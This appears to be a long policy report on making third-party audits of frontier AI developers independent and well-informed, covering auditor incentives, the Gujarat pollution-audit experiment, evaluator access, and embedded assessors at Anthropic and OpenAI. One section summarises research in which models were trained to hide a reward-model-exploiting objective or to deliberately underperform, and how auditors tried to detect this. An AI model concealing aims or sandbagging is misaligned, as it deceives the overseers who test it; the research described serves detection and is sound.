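The auditor's contract with the developer is the most obvious source of dependence. A developer that selects its auditor can look for a lenient one and replace one that turns out to be strict. Brundage and colleagues point out that paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve this problem, because the auditor may still believe that being hired again next year depends on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks took advantage of a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

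An auditor becomes more dependent on a client as that client supplies more of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, concern typically begins when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only the five leading developers, at equal fees, would get 20% from each. It could reduce those shares by working for other clients, but consulting for the same developers would create a new conflict of interest. An auditor that has advised a company on its safeguards will later have to judge its own advice, and may earn more from advising than from auditing. American law bars financial auditors from selling their clients certain other services for this reason, and Kalkar and colleagues want AI auditors to sell no advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They also report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture on an evaluation practice.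 Because Accenture is a consulting firm, it will need a clear boundary between evaluating and advising.

Personal ties are harder to avoid because the field is small. An evaluator may hope for a job at the developer, have worked there, own its shares or share a funder with it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the audited company, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. They fear that excluding every shareholder could leave too few experts. Friendships also form during the work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that evaluators work continuously inside developers' offices, but acknowledge that long-term proximity could compromise the evaluators' independence. They suggest that colleagues based outside the company periodically review the findings.

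An evaluator who takes no fee can still depend on a developer for access to its models and for free computing. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access to future models. Academic researchers have the same problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites evidence that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Shlegeris says that Redwood is mostly free of this pressure because losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its survival. Losing such relationships would threaten the survival of an organisation that exists to test unreleased models.

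A company can also influence the result by controlling what the auditor examines and publishes, even if it does not influence the auditor's judgment. Charnock and colleagues warn that if assessments require a developer's consent, the developer may agree more readily when it expects a good result. Even a strict audit is of little use to outsiders if the company can suppress the report. Contracts are usually confidential, and according to Brundage and colleagues the public sometimes does not even learn who the evaluators were.

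AI introduces one more form of dependence. Auditors increasingly use AI models to read logs, and an auditor who uses the auditee's own model may share its blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats this as a separate kind of independence. Suppose that the company's AI monitor and the auditor's AI reviewer each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%:

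0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.055

Using another developer's model might reduce the overlap, but it would put the audited company's secrets into a competitor's system unless the auditor ran the model privately.

### Why an honest auditor can lose clients

Suppose ten developers each need a yearly audit, and a strict firm and a lenient firm start with five clients each. Each year, two in five developers commit a material deviation. The strict firm reports every deviation and the lenient firm reports none. Half of the developers that receive a bad report change auditors. On average, the strict firm loses a fifth of its clients each year, so it has four left after one year and between two and three after three years. This happens without bribes or threats, and the lenient firm may believe that its clients' deviations are minor.

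The strict firm can also calculate what its honesty costs. If a client brings in $500,000 of profit a year and would otherwise stay for five more years, a 50% chance of losing that $2.5 million costs the firm $1.25 million on average. Leniency costs the firm money only if someone finds out, so with a 5% chance of exposure, the firm would have to stand to lose more than $25 million for honesty to be more profitable. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients could lose that much, but a specialist evaluator with only $10 million to lose would have an expected loss from leniency of at most $500,000.

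Liability therefore works best against auditors who have a lot to lose, and for breaches that are likely to be discovered. Reputation works best when the company choosing the auditor needs others to believe the report. For example, a developer has a reason to hire a strict auditor if its insurer accepts only respected ones. The Illinois law by itself mostly creates demand for a signed report by a certain date, which doesn't give developers that reason.

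Real markets show both effects. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. But the paper also mentions some evidence that pollution auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices.

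A higher chance of exposure can change an evaluator's incentives without larger penalties. If a second team rechecked one in five audits and always caught softened reports, the evaluator with $10 million to lose would face an expected loss of $2 million for softening its report, enough to make honesty more profitable. A pollution regulator in India tried a very similar approach.

### The Gujarat experiment

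In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed a false report. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and there was very little checking of the auditors' work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

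Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for audits by private firms. They placed 233 plants in a treatment group at random and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
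- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

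Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. The most striking results were for suspended particles, an air pollutant. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

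The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Many audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firms reported more pollution under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, says that by the end the treatment auditors' readings were on average statistically equal to the truth. But some misreporting continued. These auditors still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

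Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's, a 28% cut according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This estimate is less certain than the effect on false reports, because a few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it by almost half. But it makes sense that the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, because the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Readings more than ten times the limit led to these penalties or a closure warning over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings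 just above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not separate the effects, but they found signs that two of the changes mattered independently. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at control plants, though not at treatment plants, where they already expected checks. The researchers tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but warned that the effect might fade if backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

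According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. The plants pay the fixed fee themselves.

### What carries over to AI

The same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed, which is the most useful finding for AI. Gujarat's auditors were already qualified and certified, and their repeat work was limited, but these safeguards did not keep them honest. A state that regulates only who may call themselves an AI auditor should expect similarly dishonest audits.

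Random assignment would be harder in AI because there may be fewer qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Illinois might have three or four capable teams. One might have helped design the developer's safeguards, and another might lack a biologist. A lottery between the remaining two would still stop the developer from choosing its auditor, but the developer could easily guess the result and start building relationships with both teams.

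AI evidence is also harder to recheck. An engineering college could return to the same chimney ten days later and compare both readings with a legal limit. A second AI auditor could similarly recheck release dates and access logs, or rerun a test on a saved copy of the model. But two teams could honestly disagree about whether the safety committee at Calder, the invented developer, seriously considered its safeguards. Rechecks would therefore catch an auditor who ignored records more reliably than one who interpreted them generously. Paying auditors for accuracy would be a mistake for such judgments, because a regulator could reward only agreement with the second team, and auditors would learn to give the answer they expected others to give.

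Learning how a frontier developer works also takes much longer than learning where to sample a plant's wastewater. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex settings. They add that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations. This could help in AI, where a few well-known organisations do most of the auditing. But they observe that in the United States, even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable without oversight.

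Truthful reports changed the behaviour of Gujarat's worst polluters because the pollution board could shut down their plants. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that needs an audit. Independent auditors there may therefore do more to make reports accurate than to change how developers behave, unless bad publicity costs a developer far more than the fine.

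### Remedies and their costs

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" to review a financial firm. Kalkar and colleagues explain that either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer, but the firm pays in both cases. In Gujarat's permanent scheme, companies pay auditors they did not choose. If a company can neither pick the auditor nor negotiate the fee, paying the bill gives it little influence. The Gujarat experiment did not test this arrangement, though, because its auditors were paid from research funds.

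Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose a compulsory fund. Companies would pay fees into it, and a separately governed administrator would choose the auditors and pay them for completing agreed stages of work. A company could object to an auditor over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Auditors would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not favour auditors whose findings it liked.

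A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up but easier for companies to abandon. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about user content, is a working example of voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, so it cannot withdraw that money over a decision it dislikes. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board relies on Meta to top up the trust.

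Brundage and colleagues think it is promising to have insurers pay auditors, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer has no financial stake in damage above its policy limit, however, and the worst AI catastrophes would far exceed any likely limit. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because there is so little evidence about the alternatives.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness | Illinois and California law |
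|---|---|---|---|
| Random or regulator assignment | A public body must know the auditors well | Few qualified teams; officials may have their own interests | Neither requires it |
| Pooled funding | A levy and an administrator | Companies can leave a voluntary pool | Neither requires it |
| Fixed fees | Someone must estimate the work in advance | A low fee encourages shortcuts | Illinois only bars fees that depend on the result |
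| Back-checks | A second competent team | Weak on matters of judgment; the teams may collude | Neither requires them |
| Rotation | New auditors must learn the company's systems | Needs a larger supply of auditors | Neither requires it |
| Cooling-off periods | Experts lose job opportunities | Shrinks an already small pool | California bars job-seeking only during the audit |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Very little | Leaves the conflict in place | Illinois requires the audit report to describe how conflicts are managed |
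| Auditor's right to publish | Disputes over secrets | Means little if access was poor | Illinois has the developer publish a redacted report |

Charnock and colleagues note that rotation and cooling-off periods are common in nuclear regulation, banking supervision and financial auditing, but those fields have many more qualified people than AI auditing does. Brundage and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise, which is to let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors but not lead the audit. A simpler way to keep the prospect of repeat business from influencing the auditor is to appoint it for a single three-year term that the company can neither end early nor renew. That would still give the auditor time to learn the company's systems. The auditor might still hope for a job there afterwards, so this would work best with a cooling-off period.

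Giving auditors the right to publish takes little effort and is worthwhile even if the company chooses the auditor. Under a proposal by Charnock and colleagues, the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Some evaluators already publish on their own. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it has released reports on its pre-release assessments independently of developers, including one on GPT-5.5. However, Kalkar and colleagues report tensions over publication at the companies that have invited evaluators inside.

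### What current law adopts

American law has mostly adopted the easier remedies and let companies choose their own auditors. The Illinois act, as McDermott summarises it, bars auditors from any financial interest beyond the audit fee. Read strictly, that would also forbid a consulting contract. But it does not seem to cover an auditor's hope of being rehired next year, which may be the strongest pressure to be lenient.

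California's AB 1405 has a broader test, which bars an auditor from an audit if any financial, business, employment or other relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence or objectivity. This covers the appearance of impairment as well as actual impairment, and could apply to free computing or a close friendship. The act is weaker on job moves than the earlier drafts reproduced by CalMatters. Those drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final text has neither ban, so an auditor can apply for a job at the company within days of finishing the audit. The general test may still disqualify someone who left the company recently, but the registry agency would have to decide that case by case.

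Connecticut has come closer to public selection of auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot under a May 2026 law that lets the state choose up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against standards it sets. A state shortlist would stop a developer from hiring an obviously unsuitable auditor, but the developer could still choose the most lenient one on the list unless the state also assigned the auditors.

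Illinois could fix the largest gap without creating a fund or a new agency. It could let developers keep paying for audits, have a state office assign auditors from a short list of qualified teams, and set the fee before the work begins. The small number of teams would limit how random the assignments could be, but developers could no longer dismiss an auditor for reporting a breach.

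## Giving the auditor enough access

An auditor can examine only what the company lets it see, even if the company cannot dismiss the auditor. Illinois entitles auditors to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but a company might think a folder of meeting minutes satisfies that phrase while its auditor expects months of access to internal systems.

### What a company can open

Outside testers have mostly worked with a model's answers, because these are the easiest to share. But a developer holds at least seven kinds of evidence, and each helps an auditor verify compliance with a legal duty that would be hard to check without it.

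| Evidence | What it can show | A duty that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the released model | Whether the safeguards that customers encounter work | Following a framework that promises to block certain requests |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Applying the framework's capability thresholds |
| Internal workings, including the ability to retrain the model | Abilities or aims that do not appear in its answers | Making no misleading statement about the risk that a model will evade control |
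| Training data and records | What the model learned from, and what developers changed | Publishing an accurate summary of training content, as the EU requires |
| Logs of internal use | Which staff and AI agents used a model, when, and for what | Assessing the risks of internal use and sending Illinois a summary |
| Governance documents | Who approved a release, and on what evidence | Reviewing risk assessments before release, if the framework promises it |
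| Staff | What people knew, and whether they could object | Giving the senior people responsible real authority, which an Illinois auditor must assess |

A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will refuse them whether or not it knows the answers. An auditor who tests only that version can check whether the refusals work, but not whether the model has reached the framework's threshold for biological weapons. To test an agent, the auditor also needs its harness, the software that connects the model to tools and lets it act. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the model without its harness may therefore understate what the system used by the company's staff can do.

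Logs and documents matter because some of the danger arises before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, since the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo Research sells this kind of work and has an interest in the argument, but the point is hard to dispute because a finished model contains no usable record of what earlier versions did inside the company.

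### Why a model's answers may not be enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the standard case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, chiefly its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Outside-the-box access, as the paper calls it, adds the developer's code, data, documentation and internal test results.

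An auditor with black-box access discovers a failure only by trying an input that triggers it, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a prohibited answer. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether an ability that safety training suppressed comes back. The developer's records help the auditor decide where to look. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a clean result after a week of prompting is much weaker evidence than one after a full inspection.

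A white-box auditor can do everything a black-box auditor can, so the extra access should not make the search worse. How much it improves the search is an empirical question.

### The search for a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the best-known test, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a secret aim and asked teams to find it.

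The aim concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it what people supposedly prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. The researchers invented a list of such mistakes, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense. They trained the language model on documents describing the whole list, then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes. It also exploited others that it had only encountered in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than a set of separate habits. Further training taught it not to reveal the aim.

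Four teams then had up to three days to investigate. Three received the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, provoking the model into odd behaviour, and using interpretability tools that pick out concepts active inside it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

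This supports Casper and colleagues, but less strongly than it might seem from the score. Only one team had restricted access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The winners had both weights and data, so the result does not show which mattered more. The data contained documents that explicitly described the invented mistakes, a clue that an auditor of a real model is unlikely to find. The researchers also tried various methods themselves, already knowing the answer, and some methods that needed no access to the weights produced useful hints too.

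Later findings are mixed. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours that the models do not disclose when asked, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to write many varied prompts. Some interpretability tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent.

Hidden abilities seem harder to find from outside. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, while a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team could not do so reliably, and its black-box methods failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Retraining on a single correct example restored full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest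 models too, so it could raise false alarms.

At present, the best reason to demand more than a model's outputs is that the model may have hidden abilities. Finding them can require retraining the model, which an auditor cannot do through an ordinary chat window. For a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, records will usually matter more than weights, because an auditor cannot tell from a model whether a committee met before releasing it.

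### METR inside Anthropic

Developers were already widening access before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In September, after the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

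Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

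Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions. EconoTimes reports that these redactions are limited to predefined categories of sensitive information, and that Anthropic decides what falls within them. The first major report under the new access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), describes a broader power to redact "any non-public information". The arrangement is meant to show METR non-public information, so this power covers nearly everything worth adding to the report.

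METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

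Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. The deeper access METR had later gave it a better basis for its judgment but left readers less able to check that judgment. This trade-off may still be worthwhile. With the extra data, METR could say in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, even though the catastrophic risk from them was low.

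Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, had warned about this problem six weeks before the November reports. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust the evaluators' honesty but not their scientific judgment. Publication also lets competitors copy safety methods that work and makes an overly friendly evaluator easier to spot. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second reader is most useful in such cases. If the evidence cannot be made public, a regulator or another cleared evaluator should review it.

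### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors, each with its own subject.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He is probably right, because a firm whose findings are mainly for the company's own researchers is closer to a supplier than to a third-party auditor.

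Apollo Research and Transluce both published their terms, so these are known in more detail. The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* can be compared with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
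| Team | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information, by METR's account | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto by Anthropic | No use of staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms the content or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
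| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, and security researchers commonly allow about 90 days. It is harder to justify for a finding that a committee never met, because nobody can exploit it.

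Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing and facilities, and it will publish what access it asked for and what it got. Its full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's executives and will read the parts that the public cannot. But Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal-only models. That ban would be unacceptable in a legal audit because California and Illinois both require frameworks to cover internal use.

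Limited contact with staff is the other weak point. Assessors from Apollo Research may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. Assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

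The requirement that OpenAI confirm what staff say is reasonable, because one employee can be wrong about what the company did. But under the present rule, if OpenAI declines to confirm a true statement that nobody can document, the statement stays out of the report and readers learn only that OpenAI declined. A better way to handle the risk of error would be to publish the employee's account anonymously, alongside the company's denial.

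Employees may still be reluctant to talk. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work with outside organisations as they used to. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, but if staff believed it, an auditor would have reason to worry whether or not it was accurate. A right to interview employees is more useful if the law also protects them from retaliation for answering and no manager sits in the room.

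### The dispute over Apollo's access

By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of Apollo's assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company had intended to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Nightingale, a safety research group, considered the access too narrow to assess the claims that Apollo was supposed to test. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

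OpenAI's November announcement had promised Apollo access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with data, monitoring records and researchers. Access to only one part of one model's training would be hard to reconcile with the plural "models" and "checkpoints". However, "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI, and Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access might follow. Both sides can therefore defend their reading of the same sentence, as in the Codex dispute.

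An assessor under a voluntary agreement can complain or leave. An auditor carrying out a legal duty needs a way to get the evidence.

### Who decides what is "reasonably necessary"?

Suppose the auditor of Calder, the invented developer, asks for the messages in which two executives agreed to bypass the safety committee to meet a customer's deadline. Calder replies that the messages are unnecessary because the override log already proves the bypass. The auditor answers that the log records what the executives did but not whether they knew the override was for emergencies only. The auditor has the better argument, since Illinois requires a detailed assessment of internal controls. A request for every message the executives sent that year would be much harder to defend.

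The phrase is easiest to apply when the auditor is testing a specific claim, because everyone can ask what evidence would confirm or refute it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around developers' safety claims. Cotra objects that companies' current claims about loss of control are too vague to verify, and prefers open-ended investigation, in which nobody can list the necessary evidence at the start. Each approach is right for a different kind of work. An auditor can start from the claim when checking whether Calder's committee met, but someone looking for unknown dangers needs freedom to investigate unexpected findings.

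A good contract would settle most disputes before they arise:

- It lists materials that the company must produce without argument, such as every version of the framework, release logs, committee papers and unpublished test results.
- It names the staff whom the auditor may interview, and lets the auditor add others.
- It treats any further request as necessary unless the company gives written reasons within, say, five working days.
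- It sends unresolved disputes to a neutral expert who can read the material in question.
- It requires the audit report to list every refusal and explain what the auditor could not conclude as a result.

Transluce's agreement includes something like the last item, but disputes under it go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, so nobody outside the organisation decides them. The larger problem is that a company choosing among auditors can pick one who asks for weaker terms. A regulator could prevent this by publishing a list of minimum access terms that no contract may reduce, and by ruling quickly on disputes. Illinois has no such list, but its Attorney General could sue a developer that withheld necessary materials, arguing that the required audit was never done. A lawsuit would be slow, but the threat of one should strengthen the auditor's position in negotiations.

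The auditor should not have access to everything. Brundage and colleagues tie their higher AI Assurance Levels to deeper access, and a company that needs only a basic check should not have to open its whole research programme to the auditor.

### Protecting secrets without hiding the evidence

Developers' worries about access are mostly legitimate, though some of them justify keeping information from the public and not from the auditor.

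Trade secrets are a concern because evaluators also work for a company's competitors. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a person who has learned how one trains its models will still know it when visiting the other. Companies can reduce the risk by having auditors read documents on site and on company devices, and by requiring a waiting period before the same person examines a competitor. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking. A complete ban on notes would go too far because it would leave no working papers for anyone to inspect later. The auditor could instead keep notes on site in a sealed archive that the company can't read or alter.

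Auditors can run white-box tests without holding a copy of a model's weights, which a thief could steal and use to run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which auditors run these tests on the developer's own machines, or through an interface that returns only measurements of the model's internals.

Companies have another reason to keep the evidence on their own machines, because evaluators' systems can be breached. According to METR (2026), attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. However, when an auditor works on the company's machines, the company can watch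 what the auditor searches for. The contract should restrict the logs of the auditor's activity to a security team that may open them only to investigate a suspected breach.

An audit that involves dangerous knowledge needs tiers of clearance. Two biologists might read a model's full answers about a pathogen, while the lead auditor sees the biologists' scores and reasons, and the public sees the conclusion. Two specialists are needed because the rest of the team cannot check their work. If judging the answers requires classified information, a government body will have to take part.

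Legal privilege, the right to keep a lawyer's confidential advice secret, gets less attention but may be a bigger obstacle to access. In the Codex case, the best evidence of when OpenAI adopted its narrower reading could be a lawyer's memo. American courts have generally held that a company that shows such advice to an outside auditor can no longer withhold it from people who sue the company. OpenAI would therefore have a good reason to withhold the memo from an auditor, even if the memo supported its account.

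Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners suggests that a legislature could let AI companies give auditors privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, as federal law already does for American banks and their supervisors. Until then, an auditor can ask for a list of the withheld documents with their dates and subjects. It can also ask for the underlying facts, such as the date of a release decision, which do not become privileged because a lawyer was copied into the email.

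These safeguards all work better if each report is redacted differently for different readers. Details that would help someone build a weapon should stay out of most versions, while trade secrets need to stay out of only the public version.

### Researchers who have no agreement

Most people who find faults in AI models have no contract with the developer. They use public accounts, and risk losing them or receiving legal threats if they run tests that the terms of service forbid, such as trying to defeat a safeguard.

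*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules on disclosure and privacy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for that work, and independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies. The second commitment matters because a company can stop a study by closing an account long before any case reaches court.

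American law only partly protects people who audit AI systems. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking statute. That policy concerns security flaws, so it may not protect someone studying whether a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, and it does not stop a company from suing. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, declined to exempt AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because many of the obstacles researchers described came from other sources, such as companies' terms of service.

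A safe harbour for researchers can depend on their conduct, such as reporting a flaw privately first, keeping dangerous outputs secret and leaving other people's data alone. Developers object that criminals would call themselves researchers, but the safe harbour need not protect anyone who breaks these conditions. A company could still suspend an account that appeared to be causing harm, provided the researcher had a quick appeal to someone outside the company.

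Legislators can create safe harbours much more easily than they can mandate audits, and safe harbours would also help auditors. An auditor has only a few weeks to find a weakness in a released model's safeguards, while thousands of outsiders can keep trying all year. From their reports, the auditor could learn which safeguards to examine first and which of the company's claims already look doubtful.

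## Gathering and testing the evidence

Reports from outside researchers can help an auditor decide where to look hardest at the start of an audit. Financial auditors already have detailed rules for that decision and for the fieldwork that follows. In the United States, auditors of a company's controls over its accounts follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Much of it also suits AI developers, although it was written for payments rather than model releases.

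### Planning by risk

The PCAOB wants auditors to spend the most effort where a serious weakness is most likely, and lets them skip controls whose failure would do little harm. Signs of risk include recent changes, past errors, and controls that depend on complex judgments. At Calder, the invented developer, the emergency override would rank near the top of the audit plan because two executives can use it to bypass every other control. The committee's interpretation of biology test results would also rank high because it takes judgment. Checking that each release report lists the supported languages would rank low.

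A company can predict a plan like this and tidy up the files it expects the auditor to check. Financial auditors therefore vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year. Calder's auditor could ask for every record from a randomly chosen week of the previous November.

### Following one release from start to finish

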